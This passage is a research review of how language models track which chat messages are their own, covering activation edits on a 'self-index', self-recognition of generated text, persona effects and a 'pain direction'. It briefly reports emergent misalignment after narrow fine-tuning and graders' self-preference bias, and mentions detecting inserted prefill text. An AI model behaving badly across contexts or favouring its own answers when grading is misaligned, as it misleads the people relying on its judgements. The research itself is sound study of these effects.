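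An index is not enough for recognition, since six models have one and still fail the question. Reasoning didn't help models without an index either. The eight of them that can reason claimed at most 8% of their Assistant messages. Neither the index nor recognition tracks general ability in any obvious way, since the combined level barely correlated with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and correlated only moderately with total model size.

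### Removing and installing the self-index

Correlations across models can't show that a model uses its self-index to answer. Li and colleagues therefore replaced part of the activations for one version of a text with the corresponding part from another version. Removal replaces an Assistant message's index values with those from the same text in a User message. If the model then stops claiming the message as its own, its answer depended on the Assistant values. Installation gives the User message the Assistant values to test whether they are enough to make the model claim it.

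At every layer, the researchers collected the differences between Assistant and User versions of the texts and found the eight directions that account for most of them. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, $x$ is the activation under edit and $y$ is the activation at the same token in the other version, the edit is

$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^\top$$

Removal replaces only the values along the eight directions. Suppose an activation had only three numbers and the index were the first. If the Assistant version were (5, 2, 7) and the User version were (1, 3, 9), removal would give (1, 2, 7). The edit covers the message and the tokens after it, up to the header that opens the model's reply, but not the message's own header.

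The researchers ran both edits on six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The table gives the rate of "you" before editing, then the share of the gap between the two rates that each edit closed. The last column shows removal along eight random directions.

| Model | "You" for Assistant / User message | Removal | Installation | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
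| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removing the index lowered the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in every model, but the effect of installing it varied much more. With eight directions per layer, installation closed only 9% of the gap in GLM-5.3-Flash, which went from never claiming the User message to claiming it about 3% of the time. With 64 directions per layer, installation closed between 21% and 166% of the gap, and GLM-5.3-Flash was again the lowest. In that model, the index is necessary for a claim but not sufficient.

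The evidence for MiMo and EXAONE is weaker than their high percentages suggest. Both models rarely claimed their own messages to begin with, so there was little to remove, and removing 64 random directions also closed 68% of the gap in MiMo and 55% in EXAONE. The evidence for a specific effect comes mainly from Qwen3.8-27B and the two gpt-oss models. In these models, swapping the User and System values raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 percentage points, so a change of role does not produce a claim unless the new values are the Assistant's.

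Two control questions tested whether the edits caused general damage. One asked for the last number in the message, which a model that had lost track of the message would get wrong, and the other was an unrelated multiplication. Every model got at least 93% right on both, with and without the edits.

The edits also changed next-token predictions on the message. After removal, 6–26% of the divergence between the Assistant and User versions remained. Installation moved the User version's predictions 50–98% of the way to the Assistant version's, compared with at most 10% for random directions.

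### How an edit can do more than a full swap

In MiMo, removal closed 130% of the gap because the model claimed 9% of User messages before any edit, and removal lowered its claim rate on Assistant messages below 9%. Installation closed 126%, which is more surprising because it means the model claimed edited User messages more often than real Assistant messages.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. They prove that, for small changes, when the difference between two activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

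In their two-dimensional example, the inputs differ by $(1, 0)$ and the output is the sum of the two numbers, so copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Copying only the part along a direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ moves the activation by about $(0.854, 0.354)$ and changes the output by 1.207. The extra comes from the second number, which is the same in both inputs. If the output were just the second number, copying the whole activation would change nothing, but copying along the direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would still change the output by 0.5.

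*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the illusion in that last case. The chosen direction combines a part that varies but doesn't affect the answer with a dormant part, which can affect the answer but normally stays constant. Editing activations along this direction changes the answer through a route the model was not using.

Methods that train a direction to produce the desired answer are especially prone to such excesses. On one benchmark, a trained direction typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Li and colleagues chose their directions from differences in activations without looking at the answers, which makes a dormant route less likely. Still, the more natural interpretation of MiMo's 126% and 166% is that other differences between its Assistant and User messages reduce the claim, not that its self-index is unusually clean.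 The proof supports this interpretation but doesn't establish it, because it covers small changes at one place in the network, while these edits act at every layer. Copying all directions at the same tokens would give the right reference.

### A number game that never asks who wrote a message

A model might use a special skill to answer direct questions about authorship, so Li and colleagues built a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. After an opening line from the user, a message reads "I'm the setter for this game." The user then says it is the model's turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the setter line was in an Assistant message, since that makes the model the setter, and guess a number if the line was in a User message.

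The researchers used two versions of the rules, differing by one sentence, for each of the seven model settings in the previous table, which gave 14 games. Before running the edits, they set the criteria for including a game. In eight trial games, the unedited model had to be the setter in at least half of those with an Assistant announcement and at most a quarter of those with a User announcement. It also had to finish at least three quarters of the games and answer a control question correctly.

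Nine games qualified. MiMo and EXAONE failed under both versions because they nearly always acted as the setter, no matter who had made the announcement. gpt-oss-120b failed the control question under one version. The next table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model acted as the setter.

| Model | Removal, version 1 | Removal, version 2 | Installation, version 1 | Installation, version 2 |
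|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | excluded | −100 | excluded | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |

In the trial games, these models were the setter every time with an Assistant announcement and never with a User announcement, so removal could only lower the setter share and installation could only raise it. Li and colleagues stress that no edit moved a model's role against their prediction, but neither kind of edit could have done so. The random directions are a better check, since they could have moved the role just as far and changed the share by no more than two percentage points.

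The edits sometimes changed one behaviour but not the other. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal eliminated the claim of authorship but did not change the model's role in any of 200 games. The model must therefore have had another way to tell whose announcement it was. It might have used the message's header, which the edits never touched, or some of the activation outside the eight directions. GLM-5.3-Flash, by contrast, rarely claimed a User message after installation, but in the game it often acted as if it had written one. The index clearly affects more than one kind of behaviour, but Li and colleagues' description of recognition as "a readout of the self-index" is too simple an account of how a model keeps track of its role.

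### The template's empty reasoning block

The three versions of a text differ only in their headers, but in many templates the Assistant header contains more than the word "assistant". Qwen3.8-27B's template, for example, inserts an empty reasoning block (a pair of markers with nothing between them) before every earlier Assistant message, but not before User or System messages.

When Li and colleagues dropped the block, most of the index disappeared in the mode without reasoning. Only 9 of the 64 layers still distinguished the Assistant message from the others, all of them in the first fifth of the network, and no layer did so at the response onset. The probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. By the study's rule, which requires a layer beyond the first third, the model no longer had a self-index in this mode. With reasoning on, the index remained at 51 layers on the message and 31 at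 the response onset, and the model identified 63% of its messages as its own.

All seven models that recognised their messages in the main test have templates that add tokens before an Assistant message. Recognition is therefore nested within this template property, as it is within the self-index, so comparing models can't separate the effect of the template from that of the self-index.

The block that Qwen3.8-27B's template adds to earlier Assistant messages also matters for explaining where the self-index comes from. Li and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture but no self-index, and suspect that training as an agent produces one. But the older models' templates don't add the block. Without it, Qwen3.8-27B looks much like the older models, which single out the Assistant message at 6 and 13 layers.

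Li and colleagues have several replies:

- Installing the index values makes a model claim a User message, which contains none of the added tokens.
- Two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, carry a self-index although their templates add nothing to an Assistant message.
- In the gpt-oss models, hiding the added tokens from all later tokens weakened recognition only from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger. Removal then eliminated what was left.
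- Correcting for the shift in token positions that the block causes left the index and the answers of Qwen3.8-27B unchanged.

The argument from installation is the least convincing of these. The installed values come from an Assistant message that followed an empty block, so they may carry a trace of that block, which would make a User message look as though a block had preceded it. The experiment shows that the model uses the installed values, whatever they represent. Neither phi-4 nor Granite-4.1-30B recognises its own messages, so their results show only that an index can form without added tokens.

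The gpt-oss result is much stronger, because the model still recognises its messages when it cannot access the added tokens. Gemma-4-31B also recognises its own messages without added tokens, since its template adds nothing to an earlier Assistant message. It has no self-index when the message opens the conversation, but in the natural order, where the message answers a user, it has one at the response onset at 40 of its 60 layers, and it recognises its own messages. Added tokens are therefore not necessary for recognition, although Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning depends on them heavily.

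The empty block could also be a legitimate clue that the model wrote a message. If the block comes before everything the model has written in a conversation, Qwen3.8-27B would be right to doubt a message that appears under its own name without it. But the clue would still be only formatting, which anyone who can write to the template can supply.

### An assigned role and actual authorship

None of the models wrote the ledger text. Li and colleagues chose this design because a deployed model's only record of what it has said is the conversation, which assigns every message to a role. They therefore measured how a model treats text that the template attributes to it.

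*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead requires the model to report whether all its earlier assistant content was its own or someone had inserted part of it. For the ledger text, the correct answer would be that someone inserted it. A model that claimed the text as its own would therefore be wrong, whereas the study by Li and colleagues counts the same claim as successful recognition.

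G. and Lindsey varied role and authorship separately. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Each answer appeared in an Assistant message, in a User message and without a template. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Entropy was lower on the model's own answers than on the others' in all three formats, and lower still when the answers were in an Assistant message. In the base version of the same model, entropy was almost the same on the post-trained version's answers as on other models' answers, and the format had only a modest effect.

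Role and authorship therefore have separate effects, and the self-index measures only the effect of role. Models can partly recognise their own text by its style, but they cannot use style to distinguish the versions of the ledger text because it is the same in all of them.

### Whether "own" means more than "assistant"

In every conversation that Li and colleagues used, the model played the assistant. Every Assistant message was therefore in the model's own role, so the study's measurements cannot separate a marker for "mine" from a marker for "the assistant's".

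The wording of the main question makes this worse. The option is "You (the AI assistant)", so a model could match the word "assistant" in the header with the same word in the option, without connecting either to itself. The number game avoids this wording, but a model can play it by continuing a script. If a character called ASSISTANT says "I'm the setter", a playwright can write ASSISTANT's next line, "Go ahead", without being the character.

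An activation depends only on earlier tokens, and the header that opens the model's reply comes after the test message, so the self-index on the message can't depend on who is about to speak. It measures how a network that has learned to write after the Assistant header responds to that header. The model could compare the writer of the message with the role it is now taking only at later tokens, such as the start of the response.

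G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, would question whether self-reference is separate from the concept of an assistant. The study had one model judge authorship under various personas, such as a librarian and a pirate, and describes the result as "really Assistant-recognition", on the grounds that whatever self the model has is the Assistant character. But even if G. is right, more than one system can play that character, and an assistant reading messages from another company's assistant still has to distinguish its own promises from the other's.

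Researchers could give the model a different role, as in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), where the input ends with a user header instead of an assistant header and the model writes the user's next message. At that header, a marker for the current speaker's side should apply to earlier User messages, while a marker for the assistant role should still apply to Assistant messages. *Slot Machines* offers a hint that models do track speakers in this relative way. When user and assistant took turns describing people, one set of directions represented a person the current speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. The people described by the assistant had no fixed set of directions of their own. However, these directions track whoever is speaking, and that is often not the model.

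In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) post-trained models to write the user's side of conversations rather than the assistant's. If the self-index in such a model picked out User messages, it could not be a marker for assistants. It could still be a marker for whichever role the model was trained to write, so this test would not rule out the explanation from training.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also separates the header from the role, by prompting the model with the conversation so far and asking it to write either the assistant's next message or the user's. Researchers could use this setup to compare the two roles while keeping the same header at the start of the model's output.

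### A conversation with two assistants

A cleaner design keeps the model as an assistant and adds a second assistant. The system message introduces two AI assistants, Ada and Ben, and identifies the model as Ada. Both write under the ordinary Assistant header, and each message starts with its writer's name. The ledger text can then come from Ada, Ben or the user.

| Writer of the text | Marker for the assistant role | Marker for the model's own role |
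|---|---|---|
| Ada, whom the model plays | Present | Present |
| Ben | Present | Absent |
| User | Absent | Absent |

Ada's and Ben's messages also differ in their names, so the researcher has to repeat the test with the model as Ben. Write $\bar{h}_{AB}$ for the mean activation when Ada wrote the text and the model plays Ben, and likewise for the other three cases. If each activation is a sum of parts, as in the earlier worked example, and $O$ is a part that is present only when the writer is the assistant whom the model plays, then

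$$\bar{h}_{AA} - \bar{h}_{BA} - \bar{h}_{AB} + \bar{h}_{BB} = 2O$$

The assistant role is the same in all four cases, so it cancels. The effects of the two names and of the two system messages also cancel, because each occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The sum would still include a trivial effect of name matching. When the model plays Ada and Ada wrote the text, the name in the instruction matches the name on the message, and a network can detect a repeated name without representing itself. In a control condition, the system message could name Ada or Ben as the first speaker without assigning the model either role, which would preserve the match. Only a difference larger than the one in the control would count as a marker for the model's own role.

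The existing edits would also become more informative. The researcher could install the original self-index into a User message and ask whether "you", "the other assistant" or "the user" wrote it. The model should answer "you" if the index means "mine", but split its answers between "you" and "the other assistant" if the index means "an assistant's". In the number game, Ben could announce that he is the setter, and a model playing Ada should then guess, even though the announcement is in an Assistant message.

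The closest existing experiment is Xu's, which used two copies of a model, a sender and a receiver. The receiver often treated the sender's priority as its own after reading the sender's stored internal state, but never after reading a signed text message from the sender. A name in plain text can therefore be enough to keep two assistants distinct. In Qwen3-4B, placing the stored state before the receiver's own text instead of on top of it reduced these errors from 49% to 5%.

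The receiver's apparently better sense of ownership did not extend to the other copy. After the change, it correctly attributed the sender's priority to the sender in only 13% of answers, down from 17%, because it had largely stopped using that priority in answers about anyone. In a test with two assistants, researchers therefore need to ask about Ben's messages as well as Ada's, since a model can avoid claiming Ben's words without knowing that they are Ben's.

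## Recognising one's own text and recognising any assistant's text

A model can use a role header or a name at the start of a message to identify who wrote it. Without them, the model can use only the text itself. In a typical test, the user shows the model a one-sentence summary of a news article and asks whether the model or someone else wrote the summary.

A model that correctly identifies a text as its own may be recognising its own output, or only the kind of text that AI assistants write. Suppose a test uses summaries, half written by the tested model and half by journalists. A model that labels every tidy, even-tempered summary as its own will score well, although it would also label any other assistant's summaries that way. To separate the two abilities, researchers need to include texts by other assistants.

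### The self-recognition vector in Llama 3 8B

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether the model could recognise its own summaries and continuations of texts from four datasets. When shown its own text beside a human's, the model picked its own more often than chance in all four. It could also usually tell its own text from those of other AI models, but its texts were often longer than theirs. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, most or all of this second ability disappeared, though the model could still tell its own texts from human ones. Judging one text at a time was harder. When asked whether it had written a text, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human's in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The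 base model's rate was close to 50%.

To find a direction for these judgements, the researchers started with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had judged confidently and correctly. They asked the model about the texts again with two options, such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me", and varied which letter meant which. The model got both texts right in 290 pairs. The researchers subtracted the mean activation for the human texts in these pairs from the mean for the model's own texts. The resulting vector could still have included the model's preparation to write a particular word, so they recorded activations on simple prompts that made the model answer "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and "I" or "She", and projected the differences between those answers out of the vector.

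Adding the vector around layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written essentially every text, regardless of author, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Removing the vector at layer 16 lowered the rate of claims from about 50% to under 30%. In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer token. This also changed the model's answers, including which of two texts it picked as its own.

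Steering might have produced these answers through a preference for the word "I", for one of the letters or for agreeing. Ackerman and Panickssery checked all three:

- **The word "I".** Asked for the Roman numeral for five, with "I" and "V" as options, the steered model still chose "V".
- **The answer's letter and position.** Asked for the numeral for one, the steered model chose option A even when A was "V". It followed the letter A when the options changed places, so the projection had not removed this preference completely. But when A denied authorship and B claimed it, the model chose B.
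- **Agreement.** When the user said that someone else had written a text and asked whether the model agreed, the steered model answered "No". With "Yes" as option A, however, steering could not overcome the model's existing preference for that answer. On an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect.

Many of these checks are single examples, but together they make it unlikely that the vector only controls a word or a habit of agreeing.

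These results don't show what the model counts as its own text. In the 290 pairs, every text the model claimed as its own was both its own output and chatbot prose, and every text it rejected was written by a human. The texts that most activated the vector were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. Ackerman and Panickssery note that post-training encourages the first kind of output and discourages the second. The vector may therefore combine a judgement of style with a decision to answer "me". That decision could involve a real concept of self, since the steered model also claimed to be Optimus Prime, a robot made by Tesla, but a model can decide that a text is its own from style alone.

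### Later tests with text by other assistants

Models' own text is still easy to distinguish from human text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to separate the model's short news summaries from journalists'. Even without the news article, the classifier scored 0.99 on the ranking measure used in *AxBench*, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on how well the model predicted each summary reached only 0.48. The activations clearly contain information beyond how predictable the text is, but because the comparison included only human texts, that information could be common to AI writing in general rather than specific to Llama's.

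*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did include text from other assistants. When Qwen3-8B judged texts one at a time, deciding whether it had written each, it was right less than half the time against every source. The researchers then classified the texts from the model's last-layer activations and edited those activations so that the model gave the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose to 99.5% against human text and 94% against ChatGPT, but only to 74% against DeepSeek and 66% against Llama. These figures reflect the classifier's accuracy more than Qwen's own judgement.

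Models do even worse when they have to name the author. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of them had written each of 1,000 short and 1,000 longer texts. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these families had written only 40% of the texts. When asked simply whether it had written each text, GLM-4.5 answered yes for nearly half of them.

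In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models and found that the models tended to claim whichever text seemed better as their own. A strong model therefore looks good at recognising its own text when the other text comes from a weak model, and can score below chance against a stronger one. St. Amand and colleagues estimated what accuracy would be if both models had the same rating from human voters. Estimated accuracy averaged 60% when the model chose between two texts in a user message, 54% when it judged a single text in a user message, and 52% when it judged a single text in an Assistant message. These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. The models still showed a small ability to recognise their own text that differences in rating don't explain, but text length and correctness, which the study did not control, might.

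*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) built steering vectors to counter self-preference, the tendency of a model that grades answers to favour its own. Such a vector can be useful even if we don't know whether the model recognises its own text in particular or any assistant's text.

### One model writing as 22 characters

G. separated style from authorship by having one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write in many styles. The model wrote one-sentence news summaries as itself and under instructions such as "You are a pirate". Then, as the default Assistant, it judged who had written each summary, answering "Me" or "Someone else". The table gives the average probability of "Me".

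| Source of the summary | Did the tested model write it? | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | Yes | 0.85–0.88 |
| Librarian persona | Yes | 0.89 |
| Pirate persona | Yes | 0.05 |
| Base model | No | Similar to the default Assistant |
| Off-policy instruct text | Not in its ordinary way | Similar to the default Assistant |
| Human | No | Near zero |

"Off-policy" means that the text did not come from the model's own ordinary generation.

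The rates make much more sense if the model is judging whether the Assistant could have written a summary than if it is judging who wrote it. The same weights produced the summaries in the first three rows, so if the answers depended on authorship, the pirate's summaries would score about as high as the librarian's, and the base model's would score low. A librarian's summary, unlike a pirate's, could pass for the Assistant's. G. suggests that the model accepts the base model's summaries because they could pass too. The model also stops identifying its default summaries as its own when G. generates them at a very high temperature, which makes the choice of words more random.

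The model may have no better method available, because each judgement is made in a new conversation with no record of what it wrote in earlier ones. It can only compare the text with what it would be likely to write. G. nevertheless describes the model as highly accurate at telling its text from that of other language models. The high rates for base-model and off-policy text count against this description. So does St. Amand and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 70B, which would correctly tell its own text from an equally rated model's only about 53% of the time when judging single texts.

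### The entropy gap

G. looked for measurements that predict which texts the Assistant claims. One is based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. For a persona $p$, the entropy gap is

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

The first term is the model's average entropy while it reads $p$'s summaries as the Assistant. The second is its average entropy on the same summaries when it is instructed to be $p$. To use invented numbers, if the model's entropy on the pirate's summaries is 1.6 as the Assistant and 1.0 as the pirate, the gap is 0.6. For a librarian, the values might be 1.1 and 1.0, a gap of 0.1.

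Across 22 personas, the Assistant claimed fewer summaries as the gap grew ($r = -0.81$). G. also measured the distance between the mean activation at an early layer under each persona's instruction and the Assistant's mean activation. This distance correlated slightly more strongly with the claim rate ($r = -0.88$). One model wrote all of these summaries, so differences in authorship cannot explain either correlation, and the claims depend on how far each character is from the Assistant.

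Low entropy alone doesn't make the model claim a text as its own. The model predicts famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, with very little uncertainty but rarely says that it wrote them. G. also steered the model along a direction related to entropy. At the extremes, the model claimed or denied writing nearly every summary, depending on which way it was steered, whether a human or the model had written it. As with the vector in Llama 3 8B, steering controlled the answer without making it more accurate. Most of the effect came from tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, the model became less likely to claim its own text, whichever way it was steered.

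### The test with substitute personas

The model also judged the summaries while playing each of the 22 personas. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with an average probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. A simple comparison between the two characters would not predict this difference. For distinctive characters, a comparison with the Assistant worked better:

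$$\Delta H_A(g; e) = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$$

Here $g$ is the persona that wrote the text and $e$ is the persona judging it. The value is high when the model is more certain about the text when acting as $e$ than when acting as the Assistant. For example, the pirate persona tends to claim a text that suits it better than it suits the Assistant, even if the dragon persona wrote it.

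To test whether another character would work equally well as the standard of comparison, G. replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the 22 personas and ranked all 23 candidates by how strongly the result correlated with the judging persona's claims. The Assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, and no other candidate served this purpose as well. For judges that resembled the Assistant, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd. Part of that drop may be arithmetic, because when $e$ is almost the same as the Assistant, the two terms nearly cancel and leave little for the claims to correlate with.

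G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses, that its current character wrote the text and that the Assistant did. The evidence is correlational, and G. does not identify a circuit for this comparison. If the suggestion is right, the model attributes text by comparing characters, even when it is playing one of them.

### If the model's self is the Assistant

In G.'s view, a model that judges authorship by character is not failing at self-recognition, because any self it has is the Assistant. The model is then right to deny writing the pirate's summaries, since the Assistant did not write them, even though the model's weights produced them.

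Some evidence links self-recognition to a model's character. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that behaved badly across many contexts after fine-tuning on narrow tasks. In nearly every case, the same fine-tuning reduced self-recognition to about chance, as one would expect if recognition depended on the original character. Training the models to recognise their own text then restored most of their good behaviour, but training them on general-knowledge questions worked about as well, so the recovery is not evidence of a special link between self-recognition and character.

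If we accept G.'s view, which answers count as mistakes depends on how specific the Assistant character is. If the Assistant is any helpful, polite AI, recognising any assistant's text is self-recognition, and Llama would be right to claim a ChatGPT summary as its own. The generic assistant concept and the model's concept of itself would then be the same. If instead each company trains a different Assistant, claiming that summary is a mistake, and tests that use only human text and personas can't show whether the model avoids it.

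Even a highly specific character would not identify a particular speaker. Suppose two copies of Llama answer two customers in exactly the same manner, and one promises a refund. Both copies could recognise that the promise sounds like Llama's Assistant, but neither could tell from that whether it made the promise and has to keep it. Perry had the same problem in the supermarket, where he knew that a shopper was spilling sugar but not that he was that shopper.

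### Registering that it is generating now

A model writing a reply has more evidence that the text is its own than the style of a detached summary provides, because every token it produces becomes part of its next input. G. and Lindsey used entropy to test whether models detect that their input is their own output. Entropy was three to four times lower when models generated their own replies than on other text. By itself, this difference could come from the chat format or the Assistant's predictable style.

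A better comparison extends the earlier test, in which Llama had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of four other models. G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read all five sets of answers in Assistant messages, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This also held when all five wrote and read as pirates, or all as scientists. The generic assistant concept cannot explain the pattern, because assistants wrote all the answers. Unusually predictable writing by one model cannot explain it either, because every model would then have had its lowest entropy on that model's answers.

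The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3 32B, it was nearly absent before post-training. It appeared only in Assistant messages after training on example dialogues, and also in user messages and plain text after preference training.

This signal therefore avoids the main problem with the authorship question, but it may still be a response to familiar writing. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability. G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising tokens tend to reduce entropy at the next step, even in a base model, and that steering along a direction for surprise changes entropy. So a model's entropy could fall on its own text even if it doesn't represent the text as its own. G. and Lindsey leave open how the model detects its own text, and list stylistic features among the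 possibilities. The network also performs the same computation on the same tokens in the same context whether it generated them or a researcher inserted them, so any sense of "I am writing this" has to come from how well the text fits the context and the model's predictions.

Llama 3.1 70B can also report that someone else wrote the start of its reply, and this ability depends on what the model was going to write. When a user asks it to think of a food, the model has often selected one before its first word. G. and Lindsey inserted "Haggis is" as the start of the reply, and the model correctly reported an insertion. When they replaced its stored internal state for the user's request with the state from a request to describe haggis, the model stopped reporting the insertion. The same change had this effect in all five subjects they tested, although the words in the reply stayed the same. Adding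 only the part of the change related to entropy and surprise had no effect, so these reports use a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models compare their earlier intentions with the text produced, and proposed this as a possible basis for self-recognition. This comparison tests authorship more directly than a judgement of style does, because another assistant's reply could be typical in style but differ from what the model had planned. However, inserted text that matches the plan can pass this check, and the model cannot apply it to a summary from a conversation it no longer has. Style also affects whether models report inserted text. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often after another model had reworded it, and imitating a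 model's own replies made detection less likely.

### Texts by other assistants in a matched style

A clean test would vary authorship and style separately. Another assistant would answer the same prompts as the tested model, imitating its style and matching the length and quality of its texts. Both models would also write in the style of a pirate. The next table shows the results that two kinds of recognition would produce for the four groups of texts.

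| Text | "Could the Assistant have written this?" | Recognition of its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model, Assistant style | Claims | Claims |
| Other assistant, same style | Claims | Denies |
| Tested model, pirate style | Denies | Claims |
| Other assistant, pirate style | Denies | Denies |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most because it holds the Assistant's style constant while the author changes. The shared personas of G. and Lindsey come close to this design, but two models given the same persona, such as a pirate, may still write in different styles. Their experiment also measured entropy rather than claims of authorship.

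Researchers could run the same comparison on activations. If the self-recognition vector responds equally to the first two groups, it tracks assistant-like text. They could also compute a new vector from these two groups alone and test whether it still makes the model claim or deny having written a text. A null result would be hard to interpret, because if the imitation is perfect, no reader could tell who wrote the text without a record of having written it.

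A positive result could still come from a learned link between one model's small habits of style and the answer "me". St. Amand and colleagues showed that a model can learn this link for another model's style when they trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. The training carried over to other ways of asking. When GPT-OSS ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 positions higher on average than before. A model with this training could separate Qwen's texts from closely matched ones and call them "mine", although it had written none of them.

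## Harm to the model, to the user or to whoever speaks next

A model could also represent itself as the target of what someone else writes. When a user types "You're useless", the insult concerns the model, the Assistant character and the speaker about to reply, which coincide in an ordinary chat. Tagliabue and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether their pain direction tracks the model's own pain, and they ran many controls to find out what it does track.

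### The pain direction

The core dataset has 200 sentences. Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, where cognitive pain means sustained confusion or repeated failure. The other half describe fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations, or neutral events such as a train entering a station. The researchers added "I feel:" to each sentence, recorded the activations at the colon, and used the difference between the means of the two halves as a direction. They did this in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them base models. On held-out sentences, the direction scored at least 0.91 in every model on the ranking measure used in *AxBench*. They built a second direction from sentences with a rigid template, and most of the scores below are averages over the two directions.

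Sentences about injuries that did not hurt scored well below the pain sentences, so the direction doesn't simply detect injury. The score also depends on who is in pain. When the researchers replaced "I" with "he", "she" or "they", the average score of the pain sentences fell from +0.84 to −0.07. But the "I" in these sentences is an unnamed human, so the drop is evidence about speakers in general, not about the model.

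### Scores in 420 conversations

To test the model's own case, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations, 20 for each of 21 situations. In 11 situations the user harms the model, for example by gaslighting it, insulting it, rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In five the user is suffering, and the other five are neutral. The researchers read the activation at the last token before the model's reply. They standardised the scores so that each model's 420 conversations had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative score therefore means only that a conversation scored below that model's average.

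| Direction | Harm to the model | User suffering | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

On the pain direction, harm to the model scored above user suffering in all 25 models and above neutral talk in 23. Gaslighting scored highest, at +0.85. Users in physical pain, such as from a migraine or a broken arm, scored lowest of the 21 situations, at −1.43, which is hard to explain if the direction represents pain as a topic. Threats of shutdown scored only +0.23 on pain but +0.70 on fear, as expected for threats of future harm.

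The low score for suffering users might come from the reply the model is preparing. A network's last step converts the activation into a score for each possible next token. Applied to the pain direction, this step raised the scores of "hurt", "shame" and "worthless" and lowered those of "calm", "relaxed", "fear" and "concern". The next speaker will probably express concern to a grieving user, so preparing that reply could move the activation away from the pain end.

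Conversations also differ so much that almost any direction separates them to some extent. Before standardisation, random directions had a median absolute gap of 0.49 between harm and suffering, compared with 1.10 for the pain direction built from natural sentences. The result's consistency across 25 models is therefore more impressive than the size of the gap.

### Similarity to fear and the choice of baseline

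Pain and fear look more separate in the table than they do when both are measured from the same baseline. The average cosine between their directions was only +0.12 in the table, where the researchers measured fear from neutral sentences and pain from the mean of all the controls, which included fear. When they measured both from neutral sentences, the cosine rose to +0.58. The cosine between pain and negative emotion rose from +0.21 to +0.77, higher than the +0.66 between fear and negative emotion.

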